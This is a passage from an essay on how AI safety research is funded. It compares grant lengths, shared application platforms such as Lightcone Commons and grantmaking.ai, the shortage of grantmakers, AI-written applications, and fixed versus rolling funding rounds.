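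Montgomery's suggested notice period would provide more protection. If a researcher receives $100,000 a year and the funder must give six months' notice, the funder can spend at most $50,000 on someone it no longer wants to support. With a fixed three-year grant, it could spend $200,000 after a bad first year. The funder would need to keep only six months' money in reserve for each researcher, which largely answers Chen's point about budgets. Six months is also about as much warning as porby needed to cope with a rejection. This looks like the best of the five arrangements for people with a track record, though funders may dislike having to end a grant instead of letting it run out.

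One participant imagined a funder that gives $1 million one year and automatically gives $200,000 the next. On the same terms, a researcher on $100,000 would get $20,000 in the second year, or about ten weeks' pay. This smaller grant would work more like severance pay than a second year's salary, because it would cover a typical wait for another funder's answer but not a long search for work.

Telling researchers early whether their funding is likely to be renewed costs the funder less than giving them a longer grant. Another participant thought a good relationship with a grantmaker could provide much of the benefit of a long grant, because the researcher would know what they had to achieve to get more money. Someone else replied that few of Open Philanthropy's grantees seemed to know what was expected of them or when they would get an answer. Habryka, who helped run Lightspeed Grants, was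 willing to tell applicants their chances, which he put above 95% for some. But even at 95%, one applicant in 20 would be rejected, perhaps after turning down other work.

Van Nostrand proposed bridge loans, which a lender could offer as charity or fund by charging grantmakers a fee. They would suit someone whose grant has been approved but not paid, as happened to Alexander Turner in 2023. A researcher who borrows while waiting for a decision could end up with a debt and no grant. Habryka liked the idea and said that Lightspeed's fast early grants were meant to do something similar, with the goal of eventually paying out within a day or two. At the time, those payments were also late because Lightspeed had not finished its legal and financial arrangements.

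## Whether shorter or shared applications would help

Longer grants would mean fewer applications, but funders could also reduce the work in each one by shortening the form or sharing it. A researcher who approaches three funders usually describes the same project, budget and past work three times, on slightly different forms. Staff at each funder then read the same samples and may contact the same referees. If the plan changes, the researcher has to tell all three. With a shared application, the researcher writes and updates one document that every participating funder can read.

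How much time a shared application would save depends on how long each form takes. Someone who makes three applications a year and spends a day on each would save 16 hours by writing only one. The saving would be 80 hours if each form took a week, and an hour and a half if each took 45 minutes.

### Early attempts

In 2023 the small nonprofit Nonlinear ran the Nonlinear Network, which let people apply to more than 30 AI safety donors with one application. The network later stopped taking applications, and Manifund's November 2026 survey of funders does not list it.

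Lightspeed Grants, from the same year, directed more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) counts $9.62 million in recommended grants. Oliver Habryka's team at Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, collected the applications, five paid evaluators assessed them, and software divided the donors' money among the projects. The round took about eight months of staff time, plus $20,000 for each evaluator, and Habryka thought he would need about $500,000 a year to continue. He remarked that coordinating other people's funding does not seem to pay well, and Lightspeed did not run again.

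Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, tried a shorter application in its *Request for proposals* on AI governance. Applicants began with a form meant to take no more than an hour, and could let staff share their materials with more than 20 other donors. Few independent researchers stood to benefit, because Open Philanthropy preferred first grants of at least $200,000 a year. The call has since closed. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, explains that Coefficient Giving paused it partly to give staff more time to find and create projects themselves.

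The EA Forum's *Grantmaking* page lists a proposal from late 2024 for an organisation that would run common applications for each cause area. Nobody appears to have founded it.

### How Lightcone Commons works

Habryka tried again in July 2026 with a platform that charges for coordination. An applicant to Lightcone Commons answers four questions about their current work, how they would use funding, who is involved, and logistics. Applying takes a few minutes, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, though that must assume the applicant has the answers ready. Applicants can keep editing after they submit. Habryka (2026) writes in *Lightcone Commons* that his team imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so those applicants did not have to write anything new.

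The S-Process, which SFF has used for years, then allocates the money. Each evaluator ranks the projects and states how much to give each one before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders can rank projects themselves, or rank evaluators in the same way and let the ones they trust direct the money. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

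Suppose funder A has $1 million to give away and would give a researcher up to $100,000. Funder B has $3 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so A pays $25,000 and B pays $75,000. B alone pays the next $50,000. The researcher gets $150,000, and A can spend the $75,000 it saved on the next project on its list.

If the researcher had applied to A and B separately, each funder would have had a reason to wait to see whether the other would pay. The fixed split mostly removes that reason. A could still understate its interest so that B pays more, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and one of the evaluators, thinks anyone who did this would be easy to spot. Once funders lock in their choices, they must pay within two months or Habryka will bar them from future rounds.

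Funders pay a 3% platform fee and 2% to the evaluators on top of each grant, so a $60,000 stipend costs them $63,000. The platform fee on the $45 million that Lightcone Commons expected to distribute in its first round would be $1.35 million before discounts, well over twice what Habryka said he needed to run Lightspeed for a year.

The first round was slow for anyone short of money. Applications closed on about August 22. Recommendations were due two months later, and payment could take up to another month. Someone who missed the deadline by a day could expect an answer in late January, five months later. Lightcone Commons now plans a round every month. If it keeps the second round's three-week gap between the application cutoff and the close of the round, applicants will wait between three and about seven weeks. Habryka hopes to bring the average wait down to two or three weeks, which would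 require a shorter gap.

For urgent cases, funders can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these grantors gives a researcher $10,000 and the researcher also receives funding in the next round, the first $10,000 of that funding refills the grantor's budget. Habryka wants most of the successful applicants to get at least part of their money this way within two weeks, but he limited these grants in the first round.

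At launch he expected to distribute $15–25 million. The estimate had roughly doubled by November, and Lightcone Commons has since settled the grants and published a report on them. Other programmes have begun to use the same applications. For example, anyone who applies to the Epistemics Fund also enters the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

### Public profiles on grantmaking.ai

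On grantmaking.ai, researchers and organisations keep a public profile with their plans, references and funding needs. They can send any donor the link instead of answering the same questions again. Reviewers and members of the public can comment on the profile.

The site opened with a $1 million round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Three reviewers aimed to decide by July 28, 2026, about two weeks after the priority deadline (*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, 2026). They received 581 applications and funded 33, at an average of $30,303. There were about 18 applications per grant, compared with 3.3 at the LTFF in the year to March 2023. The table shows the total hours applicants would spend per grant awarded, under three assumptions about how long an application takes.

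| Time per application | LTFF, 2022–23 | grantmaking.ai, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3 hours | 18 hours |
| One eight-hour day | 27 hours | 141 hours |
| One 40-hour week | 134 hours | 704 hours |

If an application to grantmaking.ai took about an hour and a half, applicants would spend as much time per grant as they would with a one-day application to the LTFF. A short form therefore saves each applicant time, but it saves the field no time overall if it attracts enough extra applicants.

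*Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the worst case, in which 300 people each spend a day applying for a fellowship that pays for one year of research, using more working days in total than the fellowship provides. Applications to the grantmaking.ai round probably took far less time than its grants funded. At $50 an hour, the average grant buys about 606 hours of research, so applicants would have had to spend more than 34 hours each to outweigh the research time gained. The profiles also remain useful after a rejection, because Lightcone Commons can import them.

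Reviewers screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91, nearly three times as many as the round funded, so money was short as well as reviewers' time. The organisers had hoped to give about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on August 14, they said they needed time to settle their plans, and by November they had not announced a second round.

### Short forms with quick answers

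BlueDot Impact has shortened its application forms but does not share them with other funders. Applying for a Rapid Grant of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes, and the average decision takes five days. Applying for a Career Transition Grant takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes 12 days. Applying for a Seed Grant, which funds new projects and organisations, also takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about four weeks.

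If every funder did the same, a researcher could make three applications in just over two hours, and sharing them would save little time. BlueDot's quick decisions probably help more than its short forms, because most researchers lose far more time to a funding gap than to writing applications. A researcher with six weeks of money left could apply to BlueDot and still have a month to look elsewhere after a rejection, but would have run out of money before the first Lightcone Commons round ended.

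But BlueDot's larger career grants are for people switching to full-time safety work, so they are an awkward fit for someone who has worked independently for years. The stated times are only estimates, and some applicants will probably take far longer, as some did with the LTFF's form.

### Too few people to read them

Shorter forms don't help the people who judge the answers. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF until 2023, saw its managers struggle to keep up as the fund grew. Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, applications roughly quadrupled, but applicants' chances improved because the number of grants rose nearly eightfold. The managers generally worked three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and many left. New managers needed more of Bergal's help, so decisions were delayed until she had time for them. She concluded that the fund had not stayed fast or reliable.

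SFF's 2026 round strained its evaluators in a similar way. Mowshowitz had about 30 hours to consider more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. He spent longer than that and already knew many of the applicants, but he still felt short of time and thought the process was breaking down. Applications closed on April 22, and SFF published its recommendations on September 30.

On Lightcone Commons, a screening team reads every application first, and evaluators can ignore those outside their field. Mowshowitz plans to stick to the areas he knows. This should help, but evaluators would still have little time for each application. Habryka asks them for at least 20 to 30 hours a round once they have settled in. If all 15 evaluators spend 25 hours on a round with 1,000 applications, their combined time comes to about 22 minutes per application.

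The evaluators' pay also favours large grants. An evaluator who directs $3 million earns $60,000 whether the money goes to three organisations or to 60 researchers on $50,000 each, even though assessing 60 researchers takes far more reading.

Hazell, who worked at Coefficient Giving until early 2026, estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it, but he regularly saw promising proposals fail or sit in a queue because nobody had time to assess them. His former colleague Luke Muehlhauser (2026) describes the same shortage of grantmakers in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, and says that one fewer hire usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

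Marcus Abramovitch, one of the three grantmaking.ai reviewers, doubts that the shortage is so severe. He uses rough figures of 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 people per grantmaker. If those people work in organisations of about ten, that means around three grants per grantmaker. Many of them work at companies or in government and need no grant.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post pointed out that independent researchers on short grants take up much more of a grantmaker's time per person. If all 28 were independent and lived on six-month grants, they would need 56 decisions a year. So Abramovitch's ratio may be workable for a funder of organisations but not for a fund like the LTFF. This also suggests that longer grants would reduce evaluators' workload more than shorter forms, which save some reading but don't reduce the number of decisions.

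Other popular open calls have similar odds to grantmaking.ai's. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications to a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. The programme turned some people down because it could not assess their ideas in enough depth. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* mentions funders that receive more than 100 proposals for each award.

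Sharing applications can at least get more use out of each evaluation. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a call that drew 474 applications. The team running the call funded 28 organisations, and other Coefficient Giving funds expected to support up to 16 more after seeing the applications. Those additional organisations might never have applied to the other funds.

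### Applications written by AI

Language models can now fill in a short form in seconds, which makes it even easier to apply everywhere. Nieman Reports' *What I Learned From Reading 1,334 Grant Applications* describes a journalism programme that ran every application through an AI detector. The detector rated more than 200, or about 15%, as over half AI-generated, and many of these seemed to have no real plan behind them. Detectors make mistakes, and a competent researcher may use a model to polish their English, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many applications were worthless.

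In its call for founders of new safety organisations, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions that appear AI-generated. Lightcone Commons gives evaluators AI tools and a budget to run them. Evaluators can learn less about an applicant from well-written answers than they used to, so they will probably rely more on past work, references and conversation. That helps researchers who already know the evaluators and makes a short form less useful to a newcomer.

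### Sharing judgements as well as forms

Applying to three funders helps much less if they all follow the same evaluator. With a 30% chance at each, the chance of getting at least one grant falls from about 66%, if the funders decide independently, to 30%. A shared application that led funders to rely on one evaluator could therefore save a researcher two days of writing but roughly halve their chance of funding.

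The S-Process is designed to avoid this. Nobody can veto a grant, so one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money behind them can get it funded. But evaluators can see each other's rankings by default, which may make those rankings converge. A commenter on the grantmaking.ai announcement worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or favour familiar names, and suggested collecting their views privately before any discussion. The organisers had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for that round.

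The same people also judge applications in several places. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh, who advises it, are both evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Habryka picks most evaluators, although funders can bring their own. An applicant rejected by one fund may have the same person read their application at the next.

In October 2026, SFF withdrew the rest of a grant it had recommended for John Wentworth, citing public statements he had made that it found objectionable. Two of the field's largest donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were giving through that round, and SFF's decision applied to both. If Wentworth had applied to them separately, each would have had to decide for himself.

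Sharing applications can also reduce researchers' privacy, especially on grantmaking.ai, where applications are mostly public and successful applicants must post quarterly updates. Public comments can help an unknown researcher get noticed. But a researcher may not want their employer to learn that they are trying to leave, and a public request that nobody funds could put off later donors. Bergal believed the LTFF found better grants after it stopped requiring all of them to be public. Lightcone Commons is more private. By default, only funders, evaluators and the people who make its fast grants can see an application, though they may show it to others.

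### Fixed rounds or rolling applications

JJ Hepburn thinks funders should return to fixed rounds. He proposes that a fund take applications and donations for 90 days, then close and announce decisions by a date it could easily meet. Evaluators would know their budget and could rank applicants against each other, without holding money back in case a better application arrived later. Rejected applicants would learn how many others had missed out for lack of money. Hepburn also found deadlines useful as an applicant, and thinks he applied to SFF more often than to the LTFF because SFF had deadlines.

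An LTFF manager replied that many of the fund's most valuable grants needed a very quick answer. Some applications also take much longer to assess than others, so a funding round delays the easy ones and forces the fund to reject hard ones before it has finished investigating them. Hepburn accepted this but thought different funds should serve different needs. He blamed much of the LTFF's unpredictability on its attempt to serve everyone through one form.

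Bergal had moved the LTFF from three rounds a year to rolling applications, and thought this greatly increased its impact by bringing in projects that other funders would have missed. The change also left part-time managers with a separate deadline for every applicant. The fund later announced a round for early 2025, so it seems to have moved partly towards Hepburn's view.

Lightcone Commons accepts applications at any time and makes its main decisions in rounds, but individual grantors can pay urgent applicants between rounds. This answers most of the LTFF manager's objection, provided that the grantors have enough money and will consider people they don't already know. Applicants whom no grantor funds early still know when to expect a decision, and can plan around that date if Lightcone Commons keeps to its schedule.
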